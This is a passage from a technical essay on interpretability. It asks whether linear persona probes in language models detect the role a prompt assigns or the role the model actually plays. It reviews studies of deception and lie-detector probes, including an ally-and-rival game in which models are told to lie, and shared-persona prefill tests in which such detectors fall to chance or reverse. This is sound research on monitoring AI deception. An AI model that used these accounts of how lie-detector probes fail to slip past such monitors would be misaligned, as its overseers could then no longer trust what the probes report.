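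Ally-only probes did not always follow the prescribed answer. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in these models the ally-only probes ranked rival trials by truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and began to fail only around layer 24 of 42. A persona probe could similarly follow enactment at one layer and assignment at another, with perfect accuracy on filtered data at both.

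### What pulls a probe towards one label

The data leave the choice between aliased labels open, but the fitting method still has to produce some direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. If λₖ is the variance along direction *k*, and *v*ₖ is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling to equal variance, the penalty is proportional to

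Σ *v*ₖ² / λₖ

A probe needs only a small weight to use a high-variance direction. If being told to be a doctor changes the activations more than acting as one does, an ordinary probe will tend to detect the assignment rather than the enactment.

Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, removes this preference. On a benchmark where the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird, Holstege and colleagues found that whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. On a language benchmark where the misleading cue was a negation word, whitening made no significant difference. Whitening might help a persona probe too, but a researcher would still need responses where assignment and enactment differ to test this.

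The difference-of-means direction is easier to analyse. Suppose that assignment shifts the average activation by a vector **a** and enactment shifts it by a vector **e**. In filtered data the two classes differ in both respects, so the direction is

θ = **a** + **e**

Now compare the responses that enact a doctor without the assignment with those that have the assignment but don't enact it. Their averages differ by **e** − **a**, so their average scores differ by

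θ · (**e** − **a**) = ‖**e**‖² − ‖**a**‖²

The unassigned doctors score higher on average only if **e** is longer than **a**. This argument is adapted from a derivation in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Yi-Long Lu, 2026). There, the labels are whether an answer is correct and whether the model says it is correct when asked afterwards.

Yi-Long Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from correctness labels alone, then tested it on wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. The direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. This happened in all eight transfers between mathematics and film questions, across four models, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The training data included some answers on which correctness and endorsement disagreed, so a probe can track the wrong label even when the two labels don't match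 perfectly in training. The sample included only answers that the model had judged with high confidence, and these findings may not carry over to roles.

No one seems to have measured the lengths of **a** and **e** for an occupation, but information about the prompt is easy to find in activations. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could identify, at every layer, which of five categories of system prompt a model had received. This held even for safety prompts, which barely changed the overall geometry of the activations. The 1,900 samples came from only 19 prompts, so recognising individual prompts may account for part of the accuracy. A persona probe could also rely on recognising individual prompts.

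### How often the labels agree

If half the responses have the role prompt and half don't, two behavioural rates determine how often assignment and enactment agree. Jayabahu derives the formula for instructions to lie and actual lies. Applied to roles, it is

agreement = ½ [(1 − *e*₀) + *e*₁]

where *e*₁ is the share of responses that enact the role when the prompt assigns it, and *e*₀ is the share that enact it when the prompt does not. In the invented example this is ½ [(1 − 0.02) + 0.90], or 94%. Computing it requires no probe and no activations, so any persona study that has judged its responses in both classes could report it.

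In the ally and rival game, agreement between being told to lie and lying was 100% for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B under the standard instruction, and 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a weaker instruction that only asked Gemma to consider whether revealing the bit was wise, agreement fell to 51.9%.

For occupations, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fully expressed the assigned role 80% of the time on questions from the role's own field and 26% of the time on others. Even if the model never expressed a role without the prompt, assignment and enactment would therefore agree at most 90% of the time on questions from the role's own field and 63% on others. The two are thus far from perfectly aliased in the unfiltered responses. Filtering removes much of the disagreement, but a filter that accepts partial role-play, as theirs does, leaves some of it in.

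High agreement also increases the number of responses a test requires. If a test needs at least 25 mismatches, the researcher has to collect about 25 / (1 − agreement) responses. That is 100 responses at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%, and with perfect agreement no number is enough. Qwen2.5-14B obeyed the instruction to lie on all 1,490 trials where it applied, so Jayabahu had no disobedient answers on which to test a probe. Even when there are enough mismatches, most may be of one kind. In the doctor example, only 10 of the 60 mismatches are cases of enactment without assignment.

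### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Aliasing also affects comparisons between prompts or models when the researcher trains a new probe for each one. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction about rivals for Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from a hint to an absolute rule, and left the model's weights unchanged. Jayabahu used one version as a reference and, for each of the other 14, trained a new truth probe on ally trials and scored it on rival trials. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

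When Jayabahu scored the same 14 versions with a single frozen probe, trained on the reference version, the range narrowed to between 0.875 and 1.000. The two methods differed most on one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had passed the usual test, classifying every held-out ally trial correctly.

The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread either. Two wordings led the model to lie on almost the same share of rival trials, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Jayabahu sees a related effect in the work of Natarajan and colleagues, where the instruction pair strongly influenced the deception probes. They scored all the probes on the same data, so that variation came from differences between the probes.

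Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. A mixed probe trained on the game with a stated bit fell to 0.282 when Jayabahu applied it to the version with an inferred bit, whereas probes refitted on that version reached 1.000. For persona probes, reporting both frozen and refitted results seems safest. If a "doctor" score falls after fine-tuning only when the probe is refitted, the model may not have changed in the way the score suggests.

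### What control tasks test

The best-known check on probes is the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling, so high accuracy may say more about the probe than about the model. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. In the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

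selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which criticises the design, similarly argues that the best model for the random-tag task is a pure memoriser.

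Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences, and persona probes usually score whole responses. The simplest version would give each response a random label. No probe can predict random labels on responses it hasn't seen, so the control accuracy would be about 50%. A probe that detected only the assignment would still score close to 100% on the real labels, so its selectivity would be about 50 points, the same as that of a probe that detected enactment. It passes because it has detected a real and consistent effect of the assignment on the activations rather than memorised the labels.

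*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This conclusion is too strong when two properties share the same labels. High selectivity is good evidence that the activations contain something systematically related to the labels, but it does not show which property that is.

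A control can deal with aliasing if its random labels preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a paper on another subject, includes such a control for probes that predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position.

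For roles, the equivalent control shuffles the enactment labels separately within each assignment. In the example, the 450 and 50 labels are shuffled among themselves, as are the 10 and 490. A probe that detects only the assignment scores 94% before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity is zero. The shuffle changes nothing on the 940 responses left after filtering, because all the responses within an assignment have the same label. Every probe therefore has zero selectivity on those responses, however well it detects enactment.

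*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which studies how to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, argues that a probe should have to beat the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the two sets, as well as random labels. For assigned roles, a classifier that reads only the response would be a fairer comparison than one that can read the role in the prompt, although the response's wording can also reveal the role.

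### One variable or two

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the model may have a single internal variable for "doctor", which the prompt sets and which then shapes the response. If so, assignment and enactment would not be distinct inside the model, and it would make no sense to ask which of them a probe detects.

Equal labels do not prove that two directions exist, as Jayabahu says explicitly. The aliasing argument concerns what the training data can show, and it applies whether the model has one variable or several. Even a single variable would leave open what the probe measures. Assignment and enactment differ on each of the 60 mismatches, so a yes-or-no variable can match only one of them on each of those responses. It might match the prompt on all 60, the conduct on all 60, or the prompt on some and the conduct on the rest, and accuracy on the filtered data would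 be 100% in every case.

The variable could also be graded. A model that fails to act as a doctor might have a weaker "doctor" activation than one that succeeds, even if both are above the probe's cut-off. The probe's raw score would then contain some information about enactment that its yes-or-no predictions lack. Comparing scores among responses with the same assigned role would reveal this.

Jayabahu's game provides some evidence of more than one direction. At the final layer of four models trained by reinforcement learning, the ally-only and mixed directions had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. If the mixed probe had only reversed the sign of the ally-only one, the cosine would have been close to −1. However, probes trained on different data can differ for many reasons, and a secret bit may be unlike a persona. An instruction to be a doctor is meant to produce a doctor's conduct, so the instruction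 and the conduct could plausibly be more closely linked inside the model.

Another response is that the distinction matters little in practice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe that tracks a correlate still carries information about the property it was named for. In the doctor example, knowing the assignment does let one predict the enactment 94% of the time. But that information can come entirely from the correlation. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on synthetic text in which the representation did not contain the concept. The probe scored about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with another feature, and its accuracy rose with the correlation.

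Whether borrowed information is good enough depends on the use. A company that runs a medical chatbot already knows what its system prompt says, so it learns nothing new from a probe that recovers the assignment. It would want a probe that finds conversations in which the chatbot stops acting as assigned, or in which another of its chatbots starts giving medical advice without being told to. These are the 60 mismatches, all of which the assignment probe gets wrong.

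## The same response under different role prompts

To find out whether a probe detects the assigned or the enacted role, a researcher needs responses where the two differ. One way to get them is teacher forcing. In the doctor example, the researcher places the same answer, such as three sentences of general advice about back pain, after "You are a doctor" and again after "You are a lawyer". The researcher then applies the probe only to the activations on the words of the answer.

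A judge who sees only the answer has to give both copies the same enacted role, because they match word for word. The activations can still differ, since every token of the answer draws on the prompt through attention. For a question *q* and a fixed answer *y*, the quantity of interest is

difference = *h*(doctor, *q*, *y*) − *h*(lawyer, *q*, *y*)

If this difference is consistent enough for a probe to tell the two prompts apart on new questions, the topic, wording and length of the answer can't explain its success, because the answer is the same under both prompts. The probe must be detecting something carried over from the prompt. The honest and deceptive instruction pairs used to train deception probes have the same structure, with the same true statement following both instructions.

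### The Granularity Axis

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 75 social roles, many of them occupations. They chose 15 roles at each of five levels of granularity, the social scale at which a role operates. For example, a worried parent thinks about one family, while a central bank governor thinks about a national economy. The last two columns below give each level's average score on the axis they built, in units that differ between the models.

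| Level | Examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual | Worried Parent, Overworked Nurse | 0.54 | −0.88 |
| 2. Group | Community Organizer, Youth Sports Coach | 11.11 | 1.21 |
| 3. Organization | Hospital Administrator, University Dean | 17.25 | 2.14 |
| 4. Institution | Central Bank Governor, Education Minister | 22.61 | 3.21 |
| 5. Nation or larger | Head of State, World Bank President | 23.26 | 3.34 |

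A language model helped draft the roles and levels, and one author revised them. Five raters later assigned levels from the role descriptions alone. Their median rating matched the original level for 88% of the roles, and the other nine roles moved up by one level.

Each role had five system prompts, with openings such as "You are", "Please role-play as" and "Imagine you are". All five contain the same short description of the role, and three also name its level. The descriptions often indicate the scale too. For example, the worried parent's time horizon is "days to months", and the governor's decisions "affect millions of economic actors".

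Qin and colleagues reused the 240 questions from the Assistant Axis study, which gave 75 × 5 × 240 = 90,000 responses per model, plus 1,200 from the default assistant. They then computed a role vector for each role at layer 18. The axis is

*g* = average role vector at levels 4 and 5 − average role vector at levels 1 and 2

and a role's score is how far its vector extends along *g*. Level 3 plays no part in building the axis, so its place in the middle is a modest test of the ordering.

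Qin and colleagues measured how well the scores follow the levels using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.947 in Qwen and 0.946 in Llama. Because fifteen roles share each level but every role has its own score, even a perfect sorting would only reach about 0.98. The axis also lies close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with cosines of 0.972 in Qwen and 0.960 in Llama. That direction accounts for 53% of the variation among roles in Qwen and 42% in Llama. This is partly because the roles were chosen to range from a single person to the whole world.

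Qin and colleagues found that the ordering held on prompts not used to build the axis (correlations of 0.947 in Qwen and 0.940 in Llama) and on held-out questions (0.949 and 0.947). On held-out roles, the correlation was 0.934 in both models, but in Qwen the average no longer rose from each level to the next. The test on new prompts is less demanding than it sounds because each prompt repeats the same description of the role.

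Stricter role-play filters made little difference. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 3. Dropping answers below 2 moved the correlation from 0.947 to 0.948 in Qwen and left it at 0.946 in Llama. Dropping answers below 3 raised it to 0.956 in Qwen and 0.950 in Llama. Weak role-play therefore doesn't produce the ordering. But as with the similar filter in the Assistant Axis study, each answer is still labelled by its prompt, so these results don't separate being assigned a role from playing it.

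The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Qin and colleagues shuffled the levels among the roles 20,000 times and rebuilt the axis each time. About 13% of the shuffles in Qwen and 7% in Llama gave a correlation at least as high as the real one, because an axis built from 60 of the 75 roles in a space with thousands of dimensions can separate even arbitrary groups of roles. The shuffles reproduced the match between the axis and the direction of greatest variation much less often (*p* of about 0.001 in both models).

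These results all come from answers that the models wrote themselves, and a head of state's answers presumably contain more policy vocabulary than a parent's. When Qin and colleagues tried to control for wording with word lists, the effect of scale was no longer significant (*p* = 0.23). They consider word lists an imperfect measure and rely on fixed text instead.

### Identical continuations

Qin and colleagues used answers that the default assistant had already written as the fixed text, cut to at most 256 tokens. They fed these answers to the model after each role's prompt and a question, using 48 of the 240 questions, for 18,000 inputs per model. For each question and prompt template, the answer tokens were identical across all 75 roles. They then built a new axis from the activations on those tokens.

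The Spearman correlation was 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama, close to the values for free answers. So the roles stay in nearly the same order even when the model writes nothing and the text is identical. The caution about shuffled levels applies here too, because the new axis is scored on the same 75 roles it comes from.

Building a new axis also limits what we can conclude about existing probes. The result shows that the activations on a fixed answer contain the assigned role's scale, but the original axis, built from the models' own answers, may not pick it up, because the two axes could be quite different. In Qwen, an axis built at the end of the role prompt also ordered the roles well, but its cosine with the axis from the model's own answers was only 0.160. Random directions in a space this large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the two axes are only weakly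 related.

A persona probe could be tested directly by training it on answers the model writes freely under each role prompt, freezing it, and then running it on the same fixed answers under every prompt. If its scores still followed the assigned role, the probe would be at least partly detecting the assignment. If its scores were about the same for all the roles, it would seem to depend on what the model writes.

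### Social scale from the prompt to the answer

In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues used simpler prompts with more closely matched wording. They wrote a chain of five roles in each of eight domains. In healthcare, the chain runs from one person deciding about their own needs to a national authority coordinating policy across the country. Each prompt also asked for one of four tones, which combined neutral or concerned with ordinary or formal. This gave 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 prompts, each paired with 24 questions, or 3,840 observations per model at each position in the text. They built the axis from seven domains, used it to score the eighth, and repeated this for every domain.

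They then fitted a regression to the scores:

score = β₀ + βₛ*z* + βₐ*A* + β_f *F* + βₛₐ*zA* + βₛ_f *zF* + domain + error

Here *z* is the level, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and *A* and *F* are 1 if the prompt asks for concern or formality and 0 otherwise. The partial *R*² is the share of the variation left over after tone and domain that the three terms containing *z* explain:

partial *R*² = (SSE without scale − SSE with scale) / SSE without scale

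where SSE is the sum of squared errors. The table also gives the Spearman correlation between the five levels and their average scores, averaged over the eight held-out domains.

| Position | Qwen βₛ | Qwen partial *R*² | Qwen Spearman | Llama βₛ | Llama partial *R*² | Llama Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of role prompt | 3.144 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.887 |
| End of question | 3.182 | 0.553 | 0.987 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 1.000 |
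| Just before the answer | 3.337 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 1.489 | 0.714 | 0.987 |
| Fixed continuation | 0.979 | 0.036 | 0.925 | 0.253 | 0.153 | 1.000 |

The regression has no term for the question, so the fall in partial *R*² from 0.937 to 0.036 in Qwen doesn't mean that the role has almost vanished by the time the model reads the answer. Activations depend only on the text so far, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, so the question can't affect the scores at the end of the role prompt, and the 3,840 observations there are 160 values repeated 24 times. On the continuation, the questions and answers differ, and the regression counts all of that variation as error. The same effect appears at the end of the question, where Qwen's coefficient for scale is slightly higher than at the role prompt but the partial *R*² is only 0.553.

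The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in partial *R*² is real. In Qwen, the variance due to scale drops from about 6.7 at the role prompt to 0.8 on the continuation, while the error variance rises from about 0.45 to 21. In Llama, the variance due to scale drops from 0.49 to 0.04, and the error variance rises only from 0.17 to 0.23. If the error variance had stayed at its role-prompt level, the partial *R*² on the continuation would have been about 0.63 in Qwen and 0.20 in Llama. The effect of scale therefore weakens in both models, but by less in Qwen than the partial *R*² of 0.036 suggests. The estimate is rough because each position has its own axis. Adding a term for each question to the regression would give a better estimate.

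Scale can account for 3.6% of the variation and still leave the levels in nearly the right order because every level gets the same 24 questions and answers, whose effects cancel when one compares level averages. With five levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. Qwen's 0.925 is the average that one such swap in six of the eight domains would give. Llama's levels were in the right order in every domain.

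The held-out domains make this better evidence than the test on the 75 roles, but the axis could still depend on particular words. The prompts for the highest level all mention a national authority, policy and the country, whether the domain is housing or transport, so an axis that detected the effects of those words would transfer between domains too.

### Beyond wording, or a trace of the assignment

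Qin and colleagues conclude that social scale is a basic dimension of how models represent roles, rather than a matter of style. They also claim, more narrowly, that the ordering doesn't require differences in generated wording. The experiment with identical continuations directly supports the narrower claim.

Another explanation competes with the broader one. Because the prompts state the scale in words, a probe on the fixed answer may only be detecting a retained trace of the assignment, whether or not the model uses the role.

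A role prompt is almost guaranteed to leave some trace in the activations for the response that follows. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for standard architectures and training methods, two different inputs almost never produce the same activation at the last token. The same response after two different role prompts counts as two different inputs. The paper also reports about 5 billion pairwise comparisons of 100,000 texts, which found no two with the same activation in any of the models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. It would therefore have been unsurprising if Qin and colleagues had found only that the activations differ between roles. But the proof allows the differences to be tiny and irregular, and it doesn't imply that a single direction will put five levels in order in a domain that wasn't used to build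 it. The models evidently carry the scale forward in an organised form, which is compatible with either reading, because a trace can be organised too.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more evidence for the trace reading. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer questions under a neutral prompt, then fed each answer back to the model twice, once after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Nadaf also checked that the answer tokens were identical both times. The differences in activations between the two prompts pointed in similar directions for medicine, finance, sports and code. Their overlap was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would give 0.00078.

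Nadaf repeated the procedure with instructions about style, such as formal against casual, and these differences overlapped even more, at 0.801. Because the answer was fixed, it was equally formal after either prompt, so an instruction can consistently change the activations even when the text doesn't follow it. The persona and style directions were mostly distinct, so the persona result isn't just an effect of style. Nadaf warns that "a difference in conditioning is not a difference in behavior", and uses interventions on activations to look for evidence about behavior.

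The low cosine between Qwen's role-prompt and response axes makes it unlikely that the model just copies its state at the end of the prompt into its answers. There could still be a trace in a different direction, because a model transforms information as it processes it.

The activations may also partly reflect how badly the text fits the role. The fixed answers came from the default assistant, whose own vector lies nearest level 3 in Qwen and level 4 in Llama. Its answers probably suit an education minister better than a worried parent. A measure of misfit could therefore correlate with the levels without representing the role itself. Repeating the experiment with fixed answers written by a parent and by a minister would test this.

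For now, the trace reading seems safer because it explains the results with identical text using only what the prompts contain and what attention is known to do. The broader claim may be true, but it needs evidence about what the model does next.

### A readiness to act in role

One could reply that the trace is itself a readiness to act in the role. A doctor reading a colleague's notes isn't treating anyone, but is still prepared to. Beckmann and Butlin similarly define personas as stable profiles of dispositions, and a disposition can be present when nothing triggers it.

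A model can prepare for text it hasn't written yet. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the line began. If a server rebuilds a conversation by feeding the text back into the same model, such features become active again and influence what the model writes next. Activations on supplied text can therefore include preparation for what follows. If the probe detects that preparation, it measures something closer to enactment than to a leftover from the prompt, though it still doesn't measure conduct.

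Readiness to play a role and a mere trace of its assignment could look identical on the fixed words, but they imply different things about what the model writes next. The researcher could let the model continue from the end of the fixed answer and ask a judge who can't see the prompt which role the new text shows. The comparison has to stay within one assigned role. For example, a model with a doctor prompt throughout might start taking a patient's history after some fixed answers and go back to sounding like an AI assistant after others. If the probe's scores on the fixed text were higher for the first group, they would carry information about readiness. Equal scores would suggest that the probe detects only the assignment.

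A cheaper version needs no judge. Nadaf measures misalignment by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two prepared continuations, and the same idea would work for roles:

readiness = log *p*(doctor-like sentence | prompt, fixed answer) − log *p*(neutral sentence | prompt, fixed answer)

The question would again be whether the probe's score predicts this quantity among cases with the same assigned role. The prompts in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) would be a good starting point, since they change the model's identity by swapping a single token.

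Another test is to insert the same fixed answer early and late in a long conversation with a persona. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as such dialogues go on, the model's wording becomes less typical of the persona and more like its ordinary answers. If the probe's score stayed high while the model's behaviour drifted back to normal, that would be strong evidence for a trace. If the score fell too, the result would be harder to interpret, because the growing text may also dilute the trace.

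One could also remove the role prompt altogether. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) built personas into models by fine-tuning, and a preference probe trained only on the default assistant still worked on those models. For roles, one could fine-tune one copy of a model to act as a doctor and another to act as a lawyer, then have both read the same fixed answer with no role in the prompt. If a probe trained on prompted roles told the copies apart, it couldn't be relying on the words of a role assignment, because the prompt wouldn't contain one. Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways unrelated to the role, so the experiment would need further pairs of copies, fine-tuned on different medical and legal texts that don't involve acting in either role.

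## Different responses under the same role prompt

The opposite design keeps the role prompt fixed and changes the answer. In the doctor example, "You are a doctor" would come before two different answers to a question about back pain. In one, the model asks when the pain started and whether the patient's legs feel numb. In the other, it mentions that it is an AI and lists some common causes. The assigned role is "doctor" both times, but a judge who can't see the prompt would probably recognise a doctor only in the answer that asks questions. For a role *r*, a question *q* and two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the quantity of interest is

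difference = *h*(*r*, *q*, *y*₁) − *h*(*r*, *q*, *y*₂)

The prompt no longer predicts the label, because it is the same for both answers. A probe that detects only the assignment should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5, while a probe that detects enactment should rank the doctor-like answers higher.

The closest published test uses personas with false beliefs, and it tests lie detectors rather than persona probes. It is still useful because the false answers are the ones in which the model enacts its persona.

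### Personas with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lie detectors still work during role-play, using 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Of its 15 personas, five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. Most prompts are one short sentence, like "You are a dogmatic medieval physician." Prompts were allowed to describe the persona, but not to tell the model how to answer or state what the persona believed about the facts in question.

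Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The medieval physician's questions include whether bleeding a feverish patient will leave them weaker. Three models answered every question in one sentence under the persona prompt, and again under "You are a helpful assistant." A question stayed in the dataset only if a judge model found that all three had answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly incorrectly as the persona. After a manual review, 1,486 questions remained.

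Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it denies that the Earth is round, even though the character believes the denial. They chose this definition for safety, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it.

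They point out that the system prompt alone predicts every label in this dataset. Every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so assignment and enactment always coincide, as they do in the doctor responses after filtering.

### Shared-persona prefill

Their solution, which they call shared-persona prefill, puts both answers after the persona prompt. One of their examples is about the Moon landing:

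1. Under the assistant prompt, ask the model whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. It answers that the landing was real.
2. Ask the same question under "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." It answers that the government faked the landing on a secret Hollywood set.
3. Insert each answer after the conspiracy theorist's prompt and the question.
4. Score both answers with the probe, and do the same for the persona's other questions.

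They computed the AUROC for each persona, with truthful answers as the positive class, and averaged over the 15 personas. The table gives the results in Llama 3.3 70B for six of the nine existing probes they tested and for their new probe.

| Probe | What differs between the classes in training | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | An honest or dishonest instruction before the same true statement | 0.862 | 0.438 |
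| Zou RepE | An honest or untruthful instruction before the same true statement | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Honest or deceptive replies in role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | An honest or deceptive system prompt, and the reply | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | A true or false statement after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Cundy DolusChat | A truthful or deceptive reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
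| New probe | True or false statements, and right or wrong answers after an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe, trained on instruction pairs, separated the answers well under their original prompts but did slightly worse than chance when the answers shared a prompt. The DolusChat probe's performance barely changed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes that probe's training data as 65,000 examples, each with a system prompt containing sensitive facts, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive reply. Both replies follow the same prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to separate them.

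The two Gemma models show the same contrast. The Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe fell from 0.947 to 0.613 in Gemma 3 and from 0.915 to 0.607 in Gemma 4, whereas the DolusChat probe rose from 0.885 to 0.934 in Gemma 3 and from 0.905 to 0.955 in Gemma 4. This is encouraging for training persona probes on answers that share a role prompt, but a shared prompt is probably not enough by itself. The Marks/Bürger Lie probe was also trained on true and false statements that followed the same request, and it fell from 0.672 to 0.215 in Gemma 4. DolusChat is also by far the largest training set, so its size may have helped.

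The result for the probe from Cooney and colleagues is harder to explain by prompt detection, because a probe that detected only the prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.5. This probe's AUROC was 0.328, which means its ranking was partly reversed, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. Its output must therefore depend on the answer, or on how the answer relates to the prompt. The probe is applied to the activations on the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and a model that is still playing a conspiracy theorist might well admit to lying after it has said that the landing was real.

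### Unlikely and disobedient answers

Placing a truthful answer after a prompt that tells the model to play a conspiracy theorist creates a new confound. The answer is unlikely, since the model wrote something else under that prompt, and it violates the instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues found that, with the original prompts, Llama gave the truthful answer a higher probability than its false counterpart in 83.1% of pairs, averaged over personas. A probe that had learned to treat either likely answers or obedient answers as honest would do well on this data and badly once both answers came after the same persona prompt. Neither probe would have to detect the persona prompt apart from the answer, so a drop in performance under shared-persona prefill doesn't establish that a probe was doing so.

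They tested these possibilities with three small datasets, each of which sets the truth against one of the suspected cues:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a number game in which wrong answers earned points in earlier rounds. By the time the test question arrives, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether the reply should agree with her.
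- **Compliance.** The model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is incorrect but follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal which answer is true.

In Llama, all but one of the existing probes failed the compliance test badly, ranking the obedient wrong answers above the disobedient right ones. Their AUROCs were 0.170 for Goldowsky-Dill RepE, 0.141 for Cooney and 0.032 for DolusChat. The exception scored 0.956, but it comes from a single pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?" and had scored only 0.196 on the personas under their original prompts.

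Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that these cues explain at least part of the failure under shared-persona prefill, and they acknowledge that other confounds probably remain. Their conclusion seems right for some probes, but compliance can't be the whole explanation. The DolusChat probe did worst on the compliance test, yet the shared persona prompt barely affected it. In Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 on the personas. Putting a number in the right brackets may be a different kind of compliance from staying in character.

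Their new probe addresses the problem through its training data. Part of the data is ordinary true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The rest is questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, asked under a system prompt that orders the model to answer "No" to every question. The training set includes both answers and labels them by whether they are factually correct. The correct answer always disobeys the prompt, and the models are unlikely to give it. Each of the three models assigned more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability to the obedient one.

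The new probe scored 0.980 under the original prompts and 0.976 under the shared persona prompt. Its perfect scores on the three confounder tests in Llama are less surprising, since its training data already separated truth from obedience and likelihood. An ablation supports this explanation. Without the questions that require a wrong answer, the new probe is essentially the Marks/Bürger Lie probe, which scored 0.885 under the shared prompt and 0.105 on compliance. Adding such questions only for cities and Spanish words raised these scores to 0.975 and 1.000.

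The probe did worst on fictional personas. In Llama, its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.892 for a wizard from Harry Potter's world and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. In Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

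For a doctor probe, the equivalent training examples would include answers that ignore the prompt, such as a lawyer-like answer after "You are a doctor" and a doctor-like answer after "You are a lawyer". These would be harder to label because, while the symbol for oxygen is O under any prompt, someone has to judge whether an answer plays the role of a doctor.

### The same answers without the role prompt

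A researcher can also feed the answers that a model wrote in role back to it without the role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a version of this test as a control, placing both the persona's and the assistant's answers after "You are a helpful assistant." In Llama, the AUROC was 0.819 for Goldowsky-Dill RepE, 0.991 for Cooney and 0.986 for DolusChat.

Comparing these figures with the ones under the persona prompt helps to separate the possible explanations. Suppose that a probe's score has three parts:

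score = *A*(prompt) + *B*(answer) + *C*(prompt, answer)

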